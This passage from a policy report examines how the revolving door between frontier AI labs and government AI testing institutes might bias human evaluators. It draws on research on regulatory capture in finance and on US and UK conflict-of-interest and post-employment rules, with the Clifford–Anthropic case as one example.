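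Most former officials who become directors or executives of large US companies do not join an industry they used to deal with. In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo counted 495 former government employees among 6,430 directors and executives of the largest US listed companies. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector. They argue that the effects of the revolving door depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the new job, and that one rule for all cases makes little sense.

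### People who test AI models

AI evaluators probably have far fewer employers to choose from than SEC lawyers, who could avoid joining a firm they had opposed because there were many others. For an engineer who specialises in drawing out the abilities of frontier models, only a few companies offer the highest pay, and the institutes test most of those companies' models. An evaluator who moved to a frontier lab would probably join one whose models her institute had tested, and perhaps one whose models she had tested herself. Independent testing groups, security firms and universities would give her more choice, but usually at lower pay.

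Uneven visibility makes this worse. A lab's staff talk regularly with the people testing its model, so they may know which tester was persistent and which accepted an easy answer. Other labs see much less because many of the findings stay private. An evaluator who eases off on one lab therefore risks little of her reputation with its competitors. Detailed public reports that name the testers would raise H, at least for findings that are safe to publish.

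The labs' interests are mixed, as the investment banks' were. A company wants testers who can find holes in its safeguards before criminals do, so a skilled evaluator makes herself more employable by being thorough. But the company has less reason to welcome a report that delays a launch or alarms ministers. If evaluators respond to these incentives, they will search hard for flaws but may be gentler when judging their severity. Counting only the vulnerabilities they found would not reveal this leniency.

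A lenient evaluator could also stop early. An evaluator who gave up after three days on a scaffold that needed two weeks would report a lower score, and a colleague reading the report might be unable to tell that the model could do better. In the inequality, q would be close to zero. Patent examiners have similar freedom, because they decide alone and their supervisors' approval is mostly a formality. Evaluators usually work in teams, and AISI tries to fix its tests and scoring methods before it receives a model. These practices leave less room for one person to do a favour, but they don't determine how hard the team tries.

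The institutes have no enforcement powers, which limits how much a lab can gain from an evaluator's favour. But a lab that already wants to hire people with testing experience could reward a lenient evaluator with a job at no extra cost. Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic showed staff at the US institute that a lab would hire from it. Her move would encourage them to be lenient only if they believed Anthropic had chosen her for being lenient, and there is no evidence that it did.

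Staff on fixed contracts know when they will need another job, and the shorter the contracts, the larger the share of staff in their last year at any time. There is limited evidence that officials behave differently in that year. The analysts Kempf studied treated their future employers differently in their last year. deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers in their last year charged fewer chief executives, but found no clear difference when they compared 15 lawyers' last-year cases with the same lawyers' earlier ones.

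The incentive to be lenient would be strongest for an evaluator who is on secondment from a lab or whose old job is waiting for her. She already knows her next employer, so she has little need to impress anyone else and almost no career reason to be tough on that company. Evaluators who have no job to return to and hope for several offers have more to gain from a strong record. Hiring conditions matter for them too. Patent examiners' leniency was about twice as large in years of strong job growth, so an evaluator is probably most tempted to be lenient when labs are recruiting heavily.

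Something similar to regulatory schooling could happen at a testing institute. Labs are likely to pay more for someone who has designed an ambitious new evaluation than for someone who has carefully repeated an old one. An evaluator thinking about her next job might therefore build more complicated tests than the institute needs and neglect routine checks on whether a company has fixed an earlier problem. Neglecting these checks would not be leniency, but it could benefit the company in the same way.

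Any of these effects would be difficult to measure. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions by individual examiners, whereas a testing institute has far fewer results, and its evaluators work in teams. An institute could ask a second team to repeat some evaluations without seeing the original scores. Some years later, it could check whether the original testers had missed more in models from companies that went on to hire them. With so few tests, it could detect only a large effect.

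## How shared background and long contact influence supervisors

Supervisors can favour an industry even if they don't want jobs in it. They may see its staff as people like themselves, look up to them, or want to avoid quarrels with people they see every week. A survey of Dutch financial supervisors links past work in the industry to a stronger sense of belonging to it, but only weakly to poorer supervision. It also found that years spent supervising the industry were linked to that sense of belonging nearly as strongly as years spent working in it. An agency therefore can't avoid the problem just by hiring fewer people from companies.

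### Influence without a job offer

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this kind of influence cultural capture. He wanted to explain why US regulators so often sided with banks before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that light regulation was good for the public. He argues that cultural capture works through identity, status and relationships.

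Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more readily, even when the group means very little. In experiments that sorted strangers into arbitrary groups, people gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Kwak gives an example from banking. In 2010, a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person was from the government agency that regulated the company, but replied, "No, I'm one of you."

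People also defer to those of higher status, even on subjects unrelated to the source of that status. In one experiment, players offered more money to people who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect chosen them at random. Before the crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and famous economists supported their methods. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's new risk model had to choose between old rules known to be crude and a theory backed by Nobel laureates.

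People find it harder to act against the interests of someone they know, particularly someone they will meet again. A government employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all the local inspectors of offshore oil platforms had worked for oil companies on those same platforms. Some had been friends with people in the industry all their lives. Such an inspector might find it painful to shut down a friend's platform, even with no wish to return to an oil company.

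The three routes often overlap, but each can work alone. For example, a civil servant who identifies strongly with the government and is not in awe of bankers may still be lenient with a lobbyist whose children go to the same school as hers.

Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In the 1990s, for example, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's limits, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but an official could also have honestly believed that a single standard would make credit cheaper than 50 different state rules.

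If cultural capture occurs, it may be harder to reverse than capture through bribery. A regulator who sells favours would accept a better offer from the other side, but one who has absorbed an industry's outlook may not know where her opinions came from, so neither money nor argument is likely to change them.

### The survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure the first of Kwak's routes. They surveyed supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority and analysed answers from 254 of them, who had worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors.

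The survey used a scale from one to seven to measure how strongly supervisors identified with the financial sector. The items included whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether the supervisor usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint of four. Similar questions measured how strongly supervisors identified with their own agency and with supervision as a profession.

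The table gives the main results. Each figure is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the first item, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis.

| First item | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Years of past work in the sector | Identification with the sector | +0.18 |
| Years as a supervisor | Identification with the sector | +0.14 |
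| Identification with the sector | Performance as a supervisor | −0.17 |
| Identification with the profession | Performance as a supervisor | +0.23 |
| Years of past work in the sector | Performance, apart from any effect through identification | −0.09, not statistically significant |

Past industry work therefore has only a small negative effect on performance through identification. Multiplying 0.18 by −0.17 gives −0.03, so one standard deviation more industry work, or about 6.4 years, would lower performance by about 0.03 standard deviations. Veltrop and de Haan found this indirect effect statistically significant, but few managers would notice a difference that small.

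Professional identity made a much larger difference. Among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession (one standard deviation below average), a one standard deviation rise in identification with the sector was associated with a fall in performance of about 0.37. Among those who identified strongly with their profession, the fall was only about 0.03. Veltrop and de Haan recommend induction programmes, follow-up courses and professional associations for supervisors, arguing that an agency can build loyalty to the profession more easily than it can prevent contact with industry.

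These results should be treated with care because the negative link between identification with the sector and performance depends on the statistical model. Before any adjustment, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The link appeared only when the analysis took account of people's other loyalties. That adjustment is reasonable, because people who readily identify with one group tend to identify with others too.

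The measure of performance is a more serious weakness. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not match answers to outside assessments. Instead, they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average answer was 6.1 out of seven, and the answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with people's formal yearly evaluations. Neither the answers nor the evaluations measure leniency, so at an agency where the bosses are themselves too close to industry, a deferential supervisor could score better than a stubborn one.

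An older study of decisions, cited by Veltrop and de Haan, comes closer to measuring leniency. Cohen examined the US communications regulator between 1955 and 1974 and found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported the industry's interests more than other commissioners did. But commissioners are political appointees who vote on policy, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of technical staff.

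### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a secret 27-page report, which ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, later described.

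Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that layers of internal review weakened their findings. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused. He advised the New York Fed to hire outspoken specialists and to assess employees on their willingness to disagree with managers.

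The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) recorded an 18.2% increase in the New York Fed's bank supervision staff. Many of the recruits had valuable industry experience, but the memorandum warned that they could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective".

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011, after more than 13 years as a lawyer specialising in compliance. She had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale, among other banks. The Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. During that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public in 2014.

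One dispute concerned Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander. For a fee, Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement early. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. But the law required Goldman to give the New York Fed any information it asked for.

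The same worry would be more reasonable at an AI testing institute, which depends on the labs' consent for access. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with the labs may be protecting that access, but an outsider would struggle to tell this from deference.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Silva pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule the finding after she submitted it. He fired her about a week later, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

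The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that she had unsuccessfully interviewed for jobs there three times. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether her account was true.

Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code of conduct fell short of the guidance, which supports Segarra on the substance. The recordings partly support complaints about her manner, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses. She chose what to record, and the recordings cover only one team. Beim's findings are broader and came before the dispute, so they are stronger evidence of a deferential culture.

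Industry background doesn't explain leniency in this case. Segarra, who had come from banks, took a harder line on Goldman's policy than Silva, who had joined the New York Fed as a law clerk in 1992. The pressure to hold back came largely from inside the institution. Silva wanted to challenge the Santander deal, but he said the New York Fed's general counsel "reined me in".

Segarra's immediate manager told her to sound less conclusive and not to say "definitely" unless her colleagues agreed. She would probably have scored badly on the Dutch survey's performance measure, which relied on the boss's opinion. Training recruits to think like supervisors protects the public only if the agency accepts that a good supervisor may disagree.

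In November 2014, Dudley told a Senate hearing that "our eyes are open" and that his staff were rigorous and unbiased (Gordon, *New York Fed chief on the defensive*, 2014). Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) reported plans for a major review of whether the Federal Reserve was too close to the banks it supervised.

### Labs, institutes and non-profits

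Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people they regulate, know many of them socially and face questions too technical to settle easily. He also expects it to matter more when the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share. AI testing seems to meet all these conditions. Many labs present safety as part of their purpose, so a tester may feel that she and the company's safety team are on the same side.

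The field of labs, institutes and non-profits is also small, and some people, such as Paul Christiano, have worked in all three. These careers show that the links exist, but a few well-known examples can't show how common they are across the field.

The organisations share methods and software as well as people. Sharing saves work and lets people compare results, but it can also spread mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they learned the same methods and always overlook the same things. In the second case, the second evaluation adds nothing.

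A shared outlook could also affect which dangers supervisors look for. Engineers from labs may concentrate on what a powerful model could do in a cyberattack and think less about everyday harms, such as the sexualised images that MPs complained about. But the British institute's focus on security is also government policy, so its choice of tests is poor evidence of how its staff think.

Research on industry influence over AI policy has mostly studied rules and public debate rather than the staff who test AI systems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI for signs of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence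 than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

This is reassuring about public comments, but companies have other ways to reach officials. Kwak quotes the head of the US derivatives regulator, who said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of his agency's 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations. An AI evaluator likewise learns about an unreleased model mostly from private conversations with its developer, where no university or campaign group can offer a different view. Tran and colleagues also counted what people submitted without measuring how much it changed officials' minds.

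Other work on AI and capture relies more on argument than measurement. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Dickinson (2026) prefers general law to rules written specially for a technology, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies tend to shape any such rules for their own technology. The testing institutes write no binding rules, but their testing methods could become the accepted standard. If former lab staff bring their old employers' habits, those habits could become part of that standard without any company lobbying for them.

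Some proposals would bring lab staff even closer to oversight. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a government-run system to warn of dangers in the AI systems that labs use internally. Expert groups that include lab engineers serving in rotation would respond to each report. Engineers would recuse themselves when they had a conflict of interest, which would keep them off their own employers' cases but would not help if engineers from every lab shared the same mistaken belief about what is safe.

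Mehta also proposes to weight hours of safety testing by the tester's independence and access. In his illustrative figures, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through its public interface. An hour of testing by a fully independent outsider with public access would therefore count as much as an hour by an insider with full access and an independence score of 0.2. A government evaluator who left the developer a year ago is hard to score, because she may still share the developer's assumptions about the model even though her employer is independent.

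### People who left over safety

Some former lab employees may have left because they thought the lab was careless, and they could be its strictest judges. They know what the company promised internally and have shown that they will give up money or status over a disagreement. Kwak similarly points out that people often join the US Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment from companies. Someone who accepts a large pay cut to test AI models for the government may have comparable motives.

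A supervisor who is strict towards one company is not necessarily independent. An engineer who left a lab in anger may exaggerate its faults, or be too lenient with a rival she considers more responsible. She may also reject the lab's conduct but share its view of which dangers matter and how to test for them. People often leave a job for several reasons, so an institute can't assume that everyone who mentions safety left because of it.

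Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving evaluators written findings about a model, changing only the developer's name, and asking them to rate how serious the problems are. Strict but fair evaluators would give high ratings whatever the name. Evaluators with a grudge would give higher ratings when the name was their former employer's, and loyal ones would give lower ratings.

The main obstacle is finding enough participants. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each, or 128 in all. The British institute has reported fewer technical staff than that, and only some of them have worked at a lab. Several countries' institutes would have to take part, or each person would have to rate many findings. The test would also miss any blind spot that every group shared, so researchers would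 need to include some serious problems identified by specialists from outside the field.

### Rotation between companies and through industry

In the Dutch survey, supervisors who had served longer identified more with the financial sector, by about 0.025 standard deviations per year of service. The figure for each year of past work in the sector was nearly the same, about 0.028. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that anyone's attitude changed. Supervisors who already identified with the sector may have stayed longer.

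Longer-serving supervisors also identified more strongly with their profession, but people with more years in industry showed no clear tendency to do so. Professional identity seemed to cancel most of the harm from identifying with the sector, so long-serving supervisors may be closer to the industry but better protected against its influence.

The usual way to keep professional relationships from becoming too comfortable over time is to rotate people. According to ProPublica, the New York Fed typically tries to move its examiners every few years. American rules also require the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to hand over after five years, although the accounting firm can keep the client.

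Evidence that rotation improves supervision is mixed and mostly indirect. Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisors saw weaknesses that the old team had missed, but were slow to act on them. One manager told Beim that capture set in within three weeks. If newcomers pick up deference from their colleagues that quickly, moving them to another bank every few years will do little good.

Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that rotation helps, because they found no effect of time served on identification with the sector. But their regression shows a small effect (0.14 in the table). The survey also covered identification with the financial sector as a whole, so it could not have detected whether a supervisor who moves from one bank to another loses her attachment to the first bank's managers but keeps her sympathy for bankers in general.

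An agency loses less knowledge when staff rotate internally than when they leave. In the earlier model of turnover, an agency with three-year terms works at about 83% of capacity. If an evaluator instead stays at the institute but moves to a different lab's models every three years, and takes three months to learn the new systems, there is no vacancy and capacity is about 96%. The team that tests each lab still loses a member who knew its history, but her successor can ask her about it.

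An engineer who tests models at an institute for two years and then goes back to a lab doesn't stay long enough to grow comfortable with the companies she oversees. But she arrives with friends and habits from one of them, and if she returns to government later, she will have renewed both. Her replacement will probably come from a lab too, so replacing staff every two years may not change the institute's point of view.

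Rotating evaluators between labs would break up individual relationships, but there are so few labs that an evaluator could be back at the first one within a decade. She would also keep meeting people she knew, because lab staff change employers too. A former OpenAI engineer who tests only Google DeepMind's models is separated from her old colleagues unless one of them takes a job at Google DeepMind.

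## Conflict-of-interest rules for people who move between AI companies and government

Conflict-of-interest rules can remove an evaluator's financial stake in a lab and stop her from evaluating her former employer's models. They do much less about her knowledge of other labs or the private advice she gives after leaving. Both points apply to a hypothetical researcher who leaves a frontier lab with shares in it, tests models at an institute for two years, and then returns to industry.

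### Joining with shares in a lab

The strictest US rule for people entering government is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute. It bars federal employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A particular matter concerns specific parties or a small, identifiable class of parties. *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026), a guide from the US centre's parent department, the Department of Commerce, gives the example of a policy that affects only aircraft manufacturers. So few companies build frontier models that guidance on testing them could count too. A researcher who owned shares in one lab would then have to stay out of much general work as well as work on that lab's models.

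An agency can waive the rule if it judges an employee's holding too small to affect her work. Up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares is also exempt, which might help someone with a little stock in Google's parent company but not someone with shares in an unlisted lab. Diversified investment funds are exempt too. Funds built around a theme are less straightforward, and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) issued guidance on them in 2024.

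For most people who join government from an AI lab, the cleanest way to remove the conflict of interest is to sell their shares in the lab. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly because there is no open market and the company may control when staff can trade. People who have to sell can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds.

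CAISI gave new technical staff 30 days to file their confidential disclosures, and ethics officials cannot act on shares they do not know about. An evaluator could therefore work for several weeks on a model from a company whose shares she owned, unless someone asked about them before she began.

British departments set conflict-of-interest terms through employment contracts and letters of appointment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) documents one example. Clifford, a venture capitalist with stakes in dozens of companies, became the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser in January 2025. He agreed to make no new AI investments, not to change his existing holdings without written permission, and to stay out of any decision in which he had a financial interest. He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty,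 an AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed, and he had sold it by late February.

The price cap meant that Clifford could not profit if government policy raised the company's value. The same condition could be very expensive for a lab engineer. If her shares were worth $500,000 when she signed and $800,000 when she found a buyer, she would give up $300,000, which is more than the roughly $250,000 in pay she might lose by spending two years at the US institute.

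Recusal is less of a burden for the recruit, but outsiders can find it harder to check. In August 2026, Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) reported that the new managing partner of the government's AI investment fund would stand aside from decisions that touched her interests. She had agreed the details with the permanent secretary, the department's top official. The declaration doesn't name the interests, so a reader can't tell which decisions she will stand aside from.

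### Standing aside from a former employer

The researcher would not be free to test her old lab's models straight away, even if she sold her shares. Under US ethics regulations, a government employee should stay out of matters involving a company she worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. A payment from the company outside its normal pay scheme extends this period to two years. Her agency can still let her take part if it decides that the government's need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality.

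Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, once a government employee has an arrangement about a future job, the future employer's financial interests are treated as her own. A researcher whose lab has promised to take her back would therefore have to avoid work on that lab's models for her whole posting.

One year may be too short for everyone else. The McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee on SEC officials who review company filings. They found that officials who came from industry became less biased over several years in the job. An evaluator on a two-year term could start evaluating her old lab's models after 12 months and leave government before her loyalty to the lab had faded.

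Recusal also does nothing about political objections to a former employer, which reportedly cost Collin Burns his job as director of CAISI.

### What recusal costs with only five labs

If an institute splits its testing equally among five labs and bars each evaluator from one of them, that evaluator cannot work on a fifth of the testing. At a regulator that oversees 50 firms equally, the same rule would exclude an evaluator from only 2% of the work.

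The loss is larger if her expertise lies mostly in her old employer's systems. Suppose her work on that lab's models would be worth k times as much as her work on any other lab's, and the institute tests N labs. Recusal then removes this share of her potential value:

k / (k + N − 1)

With five labs, she loses 20% if k is 1, 33% if k is 2 and 43% if k is 3. With 50 firms, she would lose less than 6% even if k were 3.

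The amount of work she misses through recusal also depends on how long the recusal lasts and on whether she starts talking to other labs about jobs. A two-year term at an institute that tests five labs contains 120 "lab-months", one for each lab in each month. In the table, all labs count as equally valuable to her.

| Labs she must avoid | Lab-months closed | Share of her term |
|---|---|---|
| Her former employer, in the first year | 12 | 10% |
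| Her former employer, in both years | 24 | 20% |
| Her former employer in both years, and two other labs in the last three months | 30 | 25% |
| Her former employer in both years, and the other four labs in the last three months | 36 | 30% |

In the last case, she could test no lab's models for three months.

Otherwise, she can work on other companies' models while recused from matters involving her old lab. The institute mainly loses the use of her inside knowledge of that lab, which may be why it hired her. It could recover some of this by having her write general guidance, for example on how to find weak points in a safety case, and having a colleague apply it to her old lab.

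The loss also falls unevenly across labs. If a team covering five labs had 12 evaluators, four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each evaluator would be barred from a fifth of the work on average. But a third of the team would be barred from testing each of those three companies' models, while everyone could test the other two labs' models. A small team could be worse off. If it had only two evaluators and both came from the same lab, nobody could test that lab's models.

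### Job talks and rival labs' secrets

Under US rules, a government employee must stay out of matters involving a company once she starts seeking work there, even if it hasn't made an offer. Sending a CV counts as seeking work, and so does any reply to a recruiter other than a refusal. If the company shows no interest in her CV within two months, the restriction lapses. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also advises anyone planning to leave government to ask an ethics official what restrictions will apply afterward.

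Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must notify their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a job. That duty doesn't cover staff who file the confidential form, which CAISI required for its technical post. They must still recuse themselves, but the centre relies on them to report the conflict. An evaluator has some reason to delay, because asking to be taken off Google DeepMind's models more or less reveals to her manager that she is job-hunting.

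By then she may know a lot about several competing labs. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a Commons committee (White, 2026), suggests how valuable such knowledge can be. METR had used Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company had removed details from the published report that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would not give them to the committee either.

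Both countries forbid former officials from using such information. The Department of Commerce, for example, bars former staff from using proprietary information or trade secrets for themselves or a new employer. A lab would take a serious risk by asking a former official for a rival's test results. But she can't forget that the rival spent six months on a training method that failed, and she can save her new team the same six months by steering them away from it, without sharing any documents.

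An institute could limit what departing evaluators know by giving each one access to only one or two companies' secrets. This conflicts with rotating evaluators between labs, which weakens personal ties but exposes each evaluator to more companies' secrets. Institutes also have their own interest in confidentiality, because labs choose how much to show them, and a company that expects its secrets to reach a competitor will probably show less.

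### Returning to industry from the US institute

The main US law on employment after government service, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits whom former officials may contact, but it doesn't stop them from joining an AI lab the day after they leave.

A former official may never try to influence the government on a lab's behalf over a matter involving specific parties that she worked on personally and substantially. For two years after she leaves government, the same ban covers such matters if they were under her responsibility in her last year there, even if she took no part in them. The two-year rule can therefore apply to a team leader who properly recused herself. The Department of Commerce gives the example of an official who kept out of a contract with IBM because she owned IBM shares, while a subordinate reviewed it. Breaking either rule is punishable by up to five years in prison.

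The permanent ban lasts only as long as the matter it covers, so it may be less strict in practice than it sounds. If each evaluation of a model is a separate matter, the ban will have little effect once the lab has replaced that model, but if the lab's whole testing agreement is one matter, the ban could cover new models for years.

The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) describes a further one-year cooling-off period for staff with base pay of at least $197,220. During that year they may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf to influence any official action. Calling to complain about how the agency is auditing a client would break the rule. Complaining on a lab's behalf about how the institute had tested its model presumably would too.

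NIST counts as a separate agency for this purpose, so a former senior employee of the US centre could immediately approach the rest of the Commerce Department, including the bureau that handles export controls. Only Senate-confirmed officials have to avoid the whole department.

Most evaluators would not be subject to the cooling-off period, because the top of the US institute's advertised salary range, $195,200, is about $2,000 below the 2026 pay threshold. Pay is a poor guide to how much damage someone could do by moving to an AI company, since an evaluator paid less than the threshold may have tested unreleased models from every leading lab.

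None of these contact bans prevents a former evaluator from helping a lab behind the scenes. She could explain how government testers think and draft arguments for a colleague to present to them, as long as she reveals no protected information. The colleague may contact the testers because, under the exit regulations (also on CustomsMobile), the restrictions are personal and do not extend to others. Such coaching would probably help a lab prepare for a test more than a friendly call to her old boss.

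### Returning to industry from the UK institute

Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants of every grade for up to two years after they leave. Officials set conditions for each job, so they can restrict private advice to the new employer as well as contact with government. Junior staff usually need to apply for approval only in certain cases, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. An evaluator moving to a frontier lab would probably have done both.

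The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to handle the most senior cases. In a notice about its closure on 13 October 2025, ACOBA (2025) directed former ministers to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving the most senior special advisers and officials at director general level (one rank below permanent secretary) or above. But the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) states that departments handle "the vast majority" of applications, so an ordinary evaluator's case would go to the Cabinet Office, the UK institute's parent department. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that reform needed to go further, according to Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* (2025).

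In its final months, ACOBA considered two moves to Anthropic under the Rules. One was by Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) on his case, the committee told him that for two years after leaving office he should not lobby the government for Anthropic, or advise the company on government contracts or on policies he had helped to develop. A department could set a similar condition to stop a former evaluator from helping a lab prepare for the institute's tests.

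The other application was from Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister. In its letter to him, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA was partly reassured that he had last seen government information 14 months earlier, because AI changes so quickly. But it still thought it would be hard to show that everything he had known was obsolete. An evaluator who moved straight from the institute to a lab would have no such gap.

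The Rules carry no criminal penalty, so compliance depends largely on the former official and the new employer. Anthropic promised in writing to comply in both cases.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The best-known British dispute of 2026 was over Matt Clifford's plan to hold a job at an AI lab while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA funds research and has no role in overseeing AI, but Clifford had a link to oversight through the UK institute's advisory board, which he had joined in November 2023.

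On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's new job at Anthropic. She called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports ARIA's and Anthropic's replies to the technology news site Sifted. ARIA said its parent department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed strong safeguards. Anthropic said Clifford could not see or take part in its commercial discussions with ARIA, which the agency's executives handled behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The wall mattered because ARIA pays for a commercial licence with Anthropic.

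Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody accused him of acting improperly. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

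The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's answer on 18 September. Officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, before the public heard of it on 2 September. McDonald set further conditions for Clifford's last two months: Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and ARIA was to agree no partnerships with the company and report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department manages conflicts, but did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

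A research funder can postpone partnerships with one company for two months without much disruption. Such an arrangement would be harder for a testing institute, which can't stop examining a leading lab's models just because its chair has a conflict of interest.

The case also suggests that publicity can matter more than an internal review. Officials had accepted the arrangement, but it lasted less than a week once MPs could see it. An ordinary evaluator's move is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

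### Staff who keep their pay below the trigger

A cooling-off rule that starts at a particular salary gives officials who want to keep their options open a reason to earn slightly less. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) looked for this in nearly 22 million yearly pay records of US federal staff from 2004 to 2021. Without the rule, the number of employees should change fairly smoothly from one $1,000 pay band to the next, apart from clusters at the top of pay grades. The researchers estimated that pattern for 166 agencies and checked for a surplus of people just below the salary threshold and a shortage just above it.

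Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clustering of salaries just below the trigger at 33 agencies, including the SEC. On average, the employees who gave up the most to stay below the trigger sacrificed $6,388 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary at their agency. The researchers estimate that 49.8% of the employees who would otherwise earn slightly more than the trigger hold down their pay in this way. Only 4.3% of all the employees they tracked at those agencies were ever in the $5,000 band below it.

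The SEC provides a good check because its staff were exempt from the rule until 2014 and clustered below the trigger only after that. The people who clustered had received nearly 30% more promotions over their careers than others on broadly similar pay, so they were not weak performers who had failed to win promotion. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those paid above a certain level.

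The SEC data also give some support to the rent-seeking hypothesis. The rule had reduced the job prospects of enforcement lawyers paid just above the trigger, and after 2014 they became more active than those paid just below it. But the share of lawyers in these two groups who were below the trigger rose from 64% to 94%. Those who remained above it may have been the least interested in leaving, and they might have been tougher anyway.

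### Do strict rules put good applicants off?

Critics of tighter rules argue that talented people will refuse government jobs if they can't easily leave them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their results to build a model of this trade-off.

| Change in policy | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the cooling-off period from one year to two | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish it | +1.7% | +0.18% |
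| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

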